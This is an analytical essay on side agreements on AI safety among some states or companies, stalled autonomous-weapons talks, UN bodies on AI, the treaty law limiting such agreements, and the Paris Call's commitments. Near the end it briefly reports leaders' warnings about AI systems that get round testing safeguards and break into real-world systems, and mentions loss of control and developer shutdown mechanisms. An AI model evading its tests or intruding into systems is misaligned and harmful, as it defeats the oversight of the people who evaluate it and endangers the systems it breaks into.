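# Side agreements on AI safety by some states or companies, and their merger into stalled global talks

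## What a side agreement is, and which AI talks are stalled

A side agreement is one that some states or companies make among themselves, outside wider talks, on a matter that those talks cover or should have covered. States have made such agreements on trade, weapons and police data when they did not want to wait for everyone else. The proposal for AI is roughly that a few governments or laboratories agree on safety tests for frontier models (the most capable models of their time) or on incident sharing, which means sending each other reports of serious failures, attacks and near misses. They would apply the agreement at once and hope to bring it into a worldwide arrangement later.

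Whether it is wise to merge a side agreement on AI safety into the global talks depends on the kind of agreement and on whether the talks have really stopped. People describe both loosely.

### Who agrees with whom

The wider talks are a multilateral process, meaning talks or a treaty system open to all states, or to all members of a body, in which all take part in deciding. Scholars often use "multilateral" more broadly. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from John Ruggie's classic definition, which covers any three or more states that coordinate their relations by general principles. A treaty among three neighbours would then be multilateral, and the word would no longer distinguish an agreement among some states from one among all. The narrower sense is closer to one Natorski takes from Vincent Pouliot, who treats multilateralism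 as an inclusive and institutionalised form of dialogue, distinct from two-state dealings, small-group diplomacy and coalitions of the willing.

A plurilateral agreement has more than two parties but fewer than all the states in a multilateral process. It can be part of that process, as some World Trade Organization agreements are, or outside it. A side agreement is always outside it. If twenty UN members agreed on model testing outside the UN, their agreement would be both plurilateral and a side agreement. A deal among four AI laboratories would be only a side agreement.

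Several other things look similar and do less, or do something else.

A bilateral deal mostly arranges the two parties' own dealings. In November 2026 the British and Norwegian AI ministers agreed to explore cooperation between the UK's AI Security Institute and its counterpart AI Norway, including exchanging testing practices and knowledge about the risks of advanced systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Other UN members are not expected to join that agreement.

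A summit declaration can have dozens of signatories and still contain no promise that one could hold another to. At the AI Safety Summit of 2023, 28 governments and the EU "welcomed" international efforts and recognised that safety, privacy and human oversight need attention, as Computer Weekly reported. These statements express a shared opinion, whereas in a company pledge, a company tells the public how it intends to behave. No other party has a right to complain if the company changes its mind.

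Neither of the last two gives another party a claim. Side agreements can be binding or non-binding, which considerably affects how far they can be relied on. In a binding agreement, the parties take on duties under international law or, between companies, under contract law. But even in a non-binding one, the parties make commitments to each other.

### When talks count as stalled

Talks can stall because a participant objects and the body's rules let that objection block the decision. They can stall even when participants adopt a text, if they first remove every obligation from it. They can also stall when states exchange views year after year without ever opening negotiations.

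Talks that are merely slow are not stalled. Treaties often take many years, and negotiators who settle a few more articles at each session are making progress. New bodies are harder to classify, since they too have not opened negotiations, but only because they are new. A reasonable test is whether states have asked the body to open negotiations, and how the others answered. The weapons talks in Geneva and the UN's work on civilian AI get different results on this test, although people often cite them together as proof that global AI diplomacy has failed.

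### The weapons conference of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Most of its rules are in separate protocols, five so far, on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. For more than a decade, its parties have discussed whether to add rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that many military drones do not fit that description, because a remote operator may still make every decision to strike.

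The CCW decides by consensus, so a decision passes only if no participant formally objects. Khaama Press puts the number of parties at 128, and any one of them can veto a decision.

Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* describes how resistance from Russia, the United States and others blocked agreement at the previous review conference, in December 2021, which sent the question back to an expert group. The American delegation said it preferred a non-binding text. The Swiss delegation, also speaking for Germany, regretted that some countries were abusing the consensus rule. Campaigners called the forum a dead end and suggested that a group of willing states go first and put pressure on the rest, as states had done with anti-personnel mines.

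By the autumn of 2026 the prospects looked somewhat better. The experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but had not decided whether it would be binding. In the UN General Assembly's First Committee, where a majority is enough, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in October, by the Red Cross's count. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then asked the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, to open formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon.

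The most detailed account of what followed comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, which favours a treaty, and some of his material is corridor talk about closed sessions, so his adjectives deserve some caution. The sequence of drafts is the useful part:

- On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. A plan to negotiate a protocol by 2028 nevertheless had a clear majority behind it early in the week, and a dozen states wanted the job done in one year.
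- By Thursday evening all the operative parts of that plan stood in square brackets, the diplomats' mark for wording without agreement. "Consider and formulate" had turned up as an alternative to "negotiate". The new rules would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law.
- On Friday afternoon the screen showed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight it became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same thing without the presumption.
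- At about two on Saturday morning the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had gone.

What the parties adopted is a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

The Geneva mandate is weakened less by its verb than by the noun "instrument", whose legal status the parties have left for later, and most of all by the words "by consensus", which give every objector another chance to object at each step. The committee that drafted the UN cybercrime convention of 2024 also had a mandate to "elaborate" it, under a resolution that Russia itself had sponsored, and it produced a treaty, but that mandate named a convention as the goal.

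The United States' position is less clear than Russia's. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) excerpts a Swissinfo report that lists the United States among the states that opposed a specific negotiating mandate, and Khaama Press adds Israel. Løvold describes the United States and Russia weakening the text together, but the objections he reports from the final hours are Russian. We don't know whether the United States would have held out alone. Outsiders rarely find out under a consensus rule, because one objector is enough to block agreement and the others need not reveal their positions. This gap in the evidence matters to anyone planning a side agreement, since one that lacks only Russia would carry much more weight than one that lacks both countries.

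The officials responsible for the conference read its outcome differently. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was open, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. The expert group will recommend the instrument's legal form, and a binding protocol is one option. The Swiss chair stressed that after more than ten years of discussion the parties had agreed to start drafting. That is a fair point, since a mandate to draft is worth more than one to discuss. Nakamitsu also conceded that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026, and the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

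The talks seem stalled on binding rules. The states in favour of them asked to negotiate, an objection blocked the negotiations, and the surviving text only obliges states to keep working. The path Nakamitsu describes as open still requires consensus, including from governments that resisted in 2021 and again in 2026. The drafting is moving, though. A good draft in 2028 might even help states that have given up on the CCW, because they could sign it among themselves elsewhere, much as other states went outside the common talks for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

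### Civilian AI at the United Nations

No worldwide treaty covers AI outside the military, so there is no meeting at which one government could veto a protocol to it. Natorski cites the UN advisory body that in 2024 found hundreds of AI guides, frameworks and sets of principles but no comprehensive global framework. He also notes that only a few states take part steadily in the important initiatives.

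In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies as a first step. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence about AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, brings governments together with companies, researchers and others to discuss how to govern AI. The Assembly did not ask either body to negotiate a treaty. The Panel issued its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the risks from loss of human control, on 21 September 2026. Guterres encouraged experts from AI laboratories and safety institutes to engage with it, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

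On the same day, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal at UN headquarters. The official text (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026) contains three requests. The first is that companies develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. The second is that governments and regional organisations coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. The third is that UN members "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee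 AI development*, 2026).

The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) counts 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, including two from Finland and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) confirmed three days later that France had not signed, and suggested that the absent governments might be holding out for a text of their own rather than objecting in principle. Britain's prime minister said he would rather work out safety standards in the G20, which his country chairs in 2027. Because the G20 is a small group, the British alternative to the Call is closer to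 a plurilateral route than to a UN one.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Call binds nobody, creates no agency, sets no thresholds and starts no testing programme. It is therefore much less than the beginning of a regime, though some coverage has treated it as one. It is also not a side agreement, because the signatories promise one another nothing. They are a subset of states asking companies, governments and the whole UN membership to act, which means they are petitioning the common process rather than trying to bypass it.

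Donald Trump responded within a day, telling the General Assembly on 22 September that the US government "totally rejects" any move towards what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In the same debate, Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained that a handful of technology companies were bypassing the UN and its new Panel.

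The UN track is stalled only in the weakest of the three senses, in that nobody has opened negotiations on binding rules for frontier models. The Panel and the Dialogue are better described as young. The Panel had published its first thematic brief only two months before the Geneva weapons conference ended, and the Dialogue had held its first meeting that summer. The signatories of the Call asked states to explore an institution, which falls short of tabling a mandate to negotiate one. The American speech does make the outlook poor, and it would be naive to treat it as an opening bid. But it differs in kind from Russia's objection in Geneva, because the General Assembly can open treaty negotiations by a vote, over any member's protest. The United States can still stay away, and since several of the leading AI companies are American, a treaty without it might carry little weight. A side agreement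 without the United States would have the same problem.

Some remedies for slow talks do not involve a side agreement. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, told the Security Council on 23 September that states should begin with narrow agreements that every member can support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, objected to the Call on the grounds that a global agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on. He said the EU and the US government could already hold leading developers to account by enforcing existing European law and anti-hacking laws. Anyone who argues for a side agreement has to show that it would work better than these options, as well as better than waiting.

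### The case in five premises

Put as an argument, the case for a side agreement on AI safety needs the following.

1. The common talks are stalled. For binding rules on autonomous weapons this is true. For civilian AI it is true only in the sense that nobody has opened negotiations, and a side agreement made too early could draw effort away from bodies that have barely begun.
2. A subset may bind itself. States must be free to make rules among themselves under the treaties they already belong to, and companies must be able to coordinate without breaking the law.
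3. A subset is enough to matter. Every agreement of this kind leaves room for free riders, who enjoy the benefit of others' restraint without sharing its cost. The members must gain something that survives this, or else offer a club good, a benefit from which they can exclude outsiders.
4. The agreement can be merged later. The common regime may take over its content by a decision of its own (incorporation), or outsiders may join the finished treaty one by one (accession). If neither happens, the agreement may still do some good, but as a permanent separate regime, which is a different thing from what its supporters promised.
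5. The lost scrutiny is bearable or repairable. A small group in a hurry can skip the impact assessment, a study made before the decision of its costs, its alternatives and its effects on rights and on the people affected. It can also avoid public scrutiny: publication, consultation, parliamentary examination and court review. Either the speed has to be worth that price, or someone has to be able to do the checking afterwards, while the rules are still open to change.

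## When some states may bind themselves without the rest

The second premise, that a subset of states may bind itself, is true as a starting point. States can make treaties with one another without the rest of the world's permission. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which contains the main rules on how treaties arise and what effects they have, gives every state the capacity to conclude them. The limits come mostly from promises the members have already made to other states. These limits are a real constraint for AI, because rules on AI models soon affect trade, personal data and the conduct of war, and states already have treaties on all three.

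### What makes an agreement binding

Article 2 of the Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that international law governs, "whatever its particular designation". A document's title therefore doesn't determine whether it is a treaty, and even a memorandum or a joint statement can be one. Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 obliges the parties to perform it in good faith. Article 2 gives no test for whether international law governs a text. Lawyers ask whether the states intended to create legal duties, but a government can easily deny that intention afterwards.

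In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia signed minutes of their talks about a territorial dispute between Bahrain and Qatar. The minutes allowed the parties to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice if Saudi mediation had not settled it by May 1991. Qatar did so that July. Bahrain argued that the minutes were only a record of a meeting. Its minister said that he had never thought he was committing his country, and that under Bahrain's constitution his signature could not have done so. The Court held in *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994) that the minutes were an international agreement, because they listed commitments that both governments had accepted. It saw no need to examine what the ministers had privately intended, since the intent that counts is the one shown by the text and the circumstances.

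This case should slightly worry officials who draft AI summit statements, because a "joint statement" with agreed dates for exchanging test results could bind governments that thought they were expressing goodwill. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes significant agreements between states as binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. States that want no legal duties would therefore do well to say so in writing.

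The UN's International Law Commission, a body of jurists that clarifies and develops international law, is now working on this second, non-binding kind of agreement. In June, *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presented a provisional draft definition, which covers written agreements that "as such" create no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The definition includes agreements made by government agencies, so an arrangement among national AI safety institutes would qualify. It excludes private entities, and therefore the pledges of AI companies. The
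words "as such" are there because a non-binding agreement can still have legal relevance, for instance when a court interprets a treaty.

Article 102 of the United Nations Charter also obliges UN members to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN Secretariat, which publishes it. A party may not invoke an unregistered agreement before any UN organ, including the International Court. But registration doesn't turn a text into a treaty, as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretariat* points out, and the penalty for not registering looks weak. *Theory and practice of treaty registration*, an older article that its publisher put online in 2009, reports no case in which a UN organ had applied the penalty or a party had asked for it.

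The members of a secret pact on AI incidents would thus lose little by not registering it if they never meant to go to court. Outsiders would be harmed, because the register may be their only way to find out what others have agreed.

Ratification can take years, but Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the negotiating states apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. A group that wants tests in place before the next generation of models could use this provision instead of waiting for ratification.

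### What the members owe to everyone else

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no duties for an outside state without its consent, and Article 35 requires the state to accept such a duty expressly and in writing. Under Article 36, the parties can give a right to an outsider, or to all states, and the beneficiary is presumed to agree until it indicates otherwise. A side agreement on incident sharing could therefore promise every country a warning about a dangerous model without asking them first, but it could not oblige outsiders to send warnings back without their consent.

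Older treaties also limit what some states can agree among themselves. Suppose that Japan, Canada and India are parties to a treaty on data, and that Japan and Canada later make a stricter one. Under Article 30, the new treaty prevails between Japan and Canada wherever the two conflict, while the old treaty still applies between Japan and India. If Japan has promised Canada something that it cannot do without breaching the old treaty with India, both treaties remain valid, and Japan has to break one of them and answer for the breach. The drafters can avoid this by stating that the new treaty is subject to the old one, but then the old one prevails wherever the two conflict, even between Japan and Canada.

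Some parties to an existing treaty may also want to change it among themselves. *Agreements to modify multilateral treaties between certain of the parties only*, a legal commentary, explains why they would: amending a treaty with many parties is difficult and sometimes seems impossible, and some of them may want higher standards than the rest. Article 41 lets them do it if the treaty provides for such changes. If the treaty is silent, they may do it on two conditions:

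- The change must not affect the other parties' enjoyment of their rights or the performance of their obligations.
- It must not concern a provision from which nobody can depart without defeating the object and purpose of the treaty as a whole.

Unless the treaty provides otherwise, the group must also notify the other parties of its intention to conclude the agreement and of the change it makes. Because the group must announce its intention, it has to give notice before concluding the agreement. This gives the other parties time to protest, though they cannot veto the agreement.

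Article 41 applies to "parties to a multilateral treaty", and no global treaty covers civilian frontier models. Twenty states that agreed on model tests would have no treaty to modify, so they would not have to meet the article's two conditions or notify other states under it. Because global negotiations have not opened, such a group is freer, and the states outside it are less informed, than they would be under a weak global treaty. Article 41 still matters if the tests affect another treaty the members share, such as the WTO agreements, or if some parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention want to go further than it does.

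### Obligation, precision and delegation

A treaty can be binding and still demand almost nothing. Abbott and colleagues offer a better measure than the plain division into binding and non-binding. They rate an arrangement on three properties, each a matter of degree:

- Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds the actors, so that others can judge their conduct by the procedures and standards of international law.
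- Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids.
- Delegation is the authority that the parties give to third parties, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules.

The three vary independently, as their ratings of some well-known arrangements show.

| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
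|---|---|---|---|
| WTO agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | High | High | Low |
| Vienna ozone convention, 1985 | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, the environmental plan of the 1992 Rio conference | Low | High | Moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |

The ozone convention of 1985 is legally binding, but most of its obligations are worded so generally that they amount to encouragement. An AI treaty whose parties "endeavour to promote appropriate evaluation" would have the same weakness, because nobody could show that a party had broken it. The Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, contains fairly exact commitments but is not governed by international law. Its signatories made this clear by specifying that they could not register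 it with the UN. The AI counterpart would be an arrangement among safety institutes with fixed test procedures and a three-day deadline for reporting incidents. A member that missed the deadline would face complaints and perhaps exclusion, but no legal claim.

A binding agreement is not always better than a soft one. The Vienna ozone convention led to the much more exact Montreal Protocol within two years. States can also use a soft agreement to get around a veto. Abbott and colleagues mention the social charter that every member of the European Community except Britain adopted. The others avoided a British veto by choosing a softer text, which they meant to guide later legislation. Binding agreements can also allow parties to leave. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

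Precision is unusually hard to achieve for AI. Many proposed AI treaties would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) set that threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Any threshold also becomes outdated as better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computation, and some researchers want to revise it every couple of months. No parliament can ratify amendments that quickly, so a treaty with an exact threshold must delegate the power to change it. The paper proposes letting a network of AI safety institutes oversee audits and pause development where the risks are unacceptable. That would be a lot of delegation by the standards of the table, and states that refuse a vague obligation are unlikely to accept it.

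### A weapons ban among some of the weapons convention's parties

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have not yet decided whether the "instrument" they are drafting on autonomous weapons will be legally binding. Could the states that want a ban sign their own treaty now?

A group of states could sign its own ban on autonomous weapons, because a mandate to draft one instrument does not forbid the participants to sign another. The convention has no protocol on these weapons, so arguably a ban would not modify the convention and Article 41 would not apply. If a court disagreed, the group would probably still meet the article's conditions. The convention gives no other party a right to insist that these states keep the option of using such weapons, and a stricter rule serves the convention's purpose. Notifying the other parties would be an easy precaution. The group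 could not call its text a protocol to the convention, because adding one takes consensus.

In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch and its partners asked for prohibitions on some autonomous weapons and regulation of the rest. Some states could adopt these rules without the others, but only for their own forces. An ally outside the treaty could still use the banned weapons in a joint operation, so the treaty would need a rule for what its parties' soldiers may do alongside that ally. The ally would still be bound by existing humanitarian law, which Anews notes applies to autonomous weapons, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm.

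### Tests that keep outsiders' models off the market

A group of states could forbid the sale of any frontier model until an institute in one of its members has tested it. Article 34 would not prevent this, because the treaty would not bind outside states, and outside companies would face the rule only if they wanted to sell in the members' markets. But the rule can conflict with trade law. An outside state that belongs to the WTO keeps all its WTO rights against the members, because under Article 30 the treaty that both sides have joined governs their relations. The members therefore cannot defend discrimination by pointing to their own agreement.

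It is uncertain which WTO rules apply. The agreement on technical barriers to trade, which covers goods, requires equal treatment of foreign products and forbids product rules that restrict trade more than a legitimate aim such as safety requires. But most customers reach frontier models over the internet, which makes the models look more like services, and the services agreement has different rules. One that closely fits this case requires members that recognise one another's certificates or licences to give other interested members an adequate opportunity to negotiate joining the arrangement or to agree a comparable one.

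The WTO's Appellate Body reasoned similarly about trade in goods in 1998, in a dispute over an American import ban on shrimp caught in ways that endangered sea turtles. It accepted the ban's aim but found its application discriminatory, partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries but not with those that complained. In 2001 it accepted a revised version after the United States had seriously tried to negotiate with the others too, although they had not yet agreed on a treaty.

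So a testing requirement can survive a trade challenge if it treats domestic and foreign models alike, accepts equivalent tests from elsewhere and comes with a real offer to negotiate. The weak point is probably the tests. Scholefield and colleagues describe model evaluation as an immature science, in which rewording a prompt can change the result considerably. They quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. An exporter could argue that such a test blocks trade without measuring danger. The best answer for the agreement's members is that a test contributes to safety if it catches some dangerous models, but they would have to show that it does. Writing the tests into the WTO's rules would be a separate problem, because it would need the consent of the other WTO members.

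### Incident reports that contain personal data

A useful report on an AI-assisted attack may contain chat logs, account names and network addresses, some of which identify people. If a state promises to share such reports, its own data protection law may still forbid the transfer, but Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars it from using domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. Human rights treaties also protect the people in the logs, and a side agreement among some of the parties doesn't release a government from its duties under those treaties.

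EU law can affect the form such an agreement takes. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area. Public authorities may make these transfers under a legally binding and enforceable instrument with proper safeguards. If they use a non-binding arrangement instead, they need approval from a data protection authority, and the people concerned must still have enforceable rights. A non-binding arrangement is therefore slower here, although it is usually the quicker option. National security agencies work under different rules. The states of the Prüm treaty had to settle the same conflict for police data.

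The easier solution is to share less information. To stop an attack from recurring, engineers mostly need to know the method, the model and the safeguard that failed. A treaty could require members to share these at once and let them withhold identifying details until a court or data protection authority approves their release. This would make some attacks harder to trace, particularly when the same person moves from one company's model to another's.

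### EU members and the AI Act

EU members face one more constraint, which is the tightest for civilian AI. Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives the EU exclusive competence to conclude an international agreement to the extent that doing so "may affect common rules or alter their scope". Where the EU has exclusive competence, its members may act only if it empowers them to.

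The EU's Court of Justice considered this rule in the *Pringle* judgment of November 2012. The euro states had signed a treaty outside the EU's legal order to set up the European Stability Mechanism, a fund for members in financial trouble. Thomas Pringle, an Irish member of parliament, argued that they had no right to do so. The Court upheld the treaty. In economic policy the EU only coordinates what its members do, and the Court saw no sign that the fund would affect common rules. It also allowed the Commission and the European Central Bank to work for the fund, provided that this did not change the essential character of their powers. People rightly cite *Pringle* as proof that EU members may go outside the EU's framework, but the Court also stated that Article 3(2) forbids members to conclude agreements among themselves that would affect common rules.

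The stability fund filled a gap in EU law, but for frontier models the AI Act has already filled much of the gap. The Act obliges providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce those risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. If France and Germany agreed with Japan on different compulsory tests, or on reporting incidents to a different body, their agreement would very probably affect common rules. Making the tests stricter would hardly reduce that legal risk, because the AI Act is meant to give companies one set of conditions throughout the EU, and members may often go further only where EU law sets a minimum. The regular route is for the EU itself to join the agreement, as when the Commission signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on its behalf.

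EU members have more freedom to make some kinds of agreement. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a member could join a ban on autonomous weapons. A jointly funded testing laboratory with no power over market access would resemble the euro-area rescue fund that the EU Court of Justice allowed in *Pringle*. A non-binding statement would not create a duty that conflicts with EU law, but a member making one must still cooperate loyally with the EU. In 2010 the Court found that Sweden had breached this duty of cooperation by proposing, on its own, to add a chemical to a global treaty while the EU was still working out a common position.

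### Lawful agreements that still constrain outsiders

A side agreement can respect all these limits and still leave outsiders little choice by the time anyone asks for their consent. If the members have large markets, foreign companies will build their models to pass the members' tests, even if their own governments object. The agreement's definitions may become the starting draft for any later global talks. The agreement may also change the law for outsiders. Under Article 38 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty rule can bind non-parties once it has become customary law, which happens when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Abbott and colleagues argue that non-binding declarations can also shape practice and expectations until custom or a more binding agreement emerges.

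The part about custom is the weakest. To become customary law, a practice has to be widespread and include the states that the rule particularly affects, which for frontier models surely means the United States and China. A state that objects clearly and persistently while the rule is forming generally stays outside it. The market effect is real, but it doesn't come from the treaty. The AI Act already applies to foreign providers that sell in the EU, without any agreement with their governments. A ban on side agreements would leave the largest markets free to set terms alone, but would stop smaller countries that need partners from setting terms at all. States outside an agreement also affect others, since a country that lets its laboratories release untested models exposes people everywhere to the result without their consent.

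This answers the objection as a point of law, but it is less convincing to a country with a small market and no frontier laboratory, which has no vote or hearing while others write the rules for the models its people use. Where no common treaty exists, such a country is not even entitled to the advance notice that Article 41 would give it. The members could still send that notice, publish the draft and take comments before they sign, which would delay them by perhaps a few months. Treaty law does not require them to do so, so the outsiders' best chance is to ask while the members still hope that they will join.

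## What the AI agreements among states commit them to

No agreement made among governments since 2024 gives them a specific legal duty to test frontier models or to report AI incidents to one another. The Council of Europe's AI convention comes closest, because it is a treaty with general duties on risk and exchanging information. The Paris Call of November 2026 deals with frontier models much more directly, but it isn't legally binding. The EU's AI Act obliges developers to evaluate models and report incidents, but it is one bloc's legislation, which other countries cannot join.

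The table compares six arrangements. Its columns on legal status, duties and checking roughly match obligation, precision and delegation, the three properties Abbott and colleagues use to measure such arrangements.

| Arrangement | Members | Legal status | Main duties | Who checks | How others join | Link to the UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six states for certain, nine by the Dutch list; nine or ten companies | Non-binding | Build a common evaluation framework and a public repository; developers keep shutdown mechanisms | National authorities and outside evaluators; no joint body | By signing | UN representatives attended; the text cites a Security Council meeting |
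| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Ten first signatories, including the EU, the UK and the US | Treaty; binds those that ratify, once in force | Manage AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A conference of the parties, from their own reports | By ratifying; most outsiders need an invitation | None formal |
| Network of AI institutes, 2024 | Ten founding members | Non-binding | None; members develop and run tests together | Nobody | At the members' discretion | None formal |
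| US–China channel and dialogue, September 2026 | Two states | Political undertaking | Set up an incident channel; discuss risks and benefits | Nobody | Closed | None |
| Military AI pledge, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | Non-binding | Twenty principles on responsibility, command and testing | Nobody | By endorsing it | None formal |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Ten states | Declaration, apparently non-binding | Cooperate on secure supply chains | Working groups, without known powers to enforce | By signing | None known |

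### Who signed the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about fifty political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. His office, the Élysée, published the resulting declaration that evening as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The meeting followed up on talks between governments and AI companies at the G7 summit in June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign the declaration.

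The Canadian and Dutch governments have published different lists of signatories. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), the Canadian list has six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups, and the prime minister's office expected to keep updating it. The Dutch list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine states, but has only nine companies.

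The three extra states, Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, all took part in the meeting. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* names the eight countries whose leaders joined Macron, and those eight plus France are exactly the countries on the Dutch list. Either the three signed a little later than the others, or the Dutch foreign ministry counted every government that attended as a signatory. The ministry can't simply have copied a guest list, because it lists nine companies and the French presidency counted only seven at the meeting. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, still counted six countries on the evening of 10 November, hours after the Dutch list appeared. Global News names Japan among the first governments to endorse the text. Six signatures are therefore certain and Japan's is probable, while the only evidence for Britain's and Sierra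 Leone's is the Dutch list.

The company lists are identical except that only the Canadian one includes Sakana AI, a Tokyo company. Both include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The number of companies is a poor measure of how much frontier development the Call covers. Black Forest Labs makes image models, Synthesia makes video avatars, and Hugging Face mainly hosts models that others have built, while Google and Meta are on neither list.

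The EU is also absent. Three of the six certain signatories are EU members, but Al Bayan found no official EU representative among the participants. If the signatories wanted to turn the Call into a treaty, the EU itself would probably have to join, because its AI Act already covers the subject.

### What the Paris Call asks of its signatories

The signatories are "committed to establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, so the rules themselves are still to be written. The text lists dangers the framework should focus on, including cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over a model. It sets no date for the framework and names no one to draft it. The framework may also be less uniform than the word "common" suggests. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states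 could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold benchmarks, risk assessments, stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Global News points out that AI companies often issue cryptic warnings about the danger of their own models, and a standard format would let outsiders compare them. But the text appoints nobody to decide which findings are sensitive, so presumably whoever holds a finding will decide. Since detailed results on biological weapons are among the most sensitive findings, the repository may hold the least information about the dangers that the Call puts first.

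The most demanding sentence on paper commits signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards". These are standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so a developer in a country without such standards has nothing to comply with. The reference to national authorities also fits the EU badly, because general-purpose models there are supervised by the Commission's AI Office, which isn't a national authority.

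Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support evaluation by independent experts, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices. A company that already admits outside evaluators on its own terms would therefore not have to change anything.

The promise on shutdown is stronger. Developers commit to mechanisms that can stop "model operations within their control", including training and internal use. That matters because a model can do damage before its developer releases it. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the leaders who appealed for control of frontier models in September had already warned of AI systems that get round testing safeguards and break into real-world systems. Still, developers promise only to have an off switch,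 and the text lets them decide when to use it. The promise also can't cover copies of a model that other people have downloaded. For those, developers only acknowledge the risk that users will remove the safeguards.

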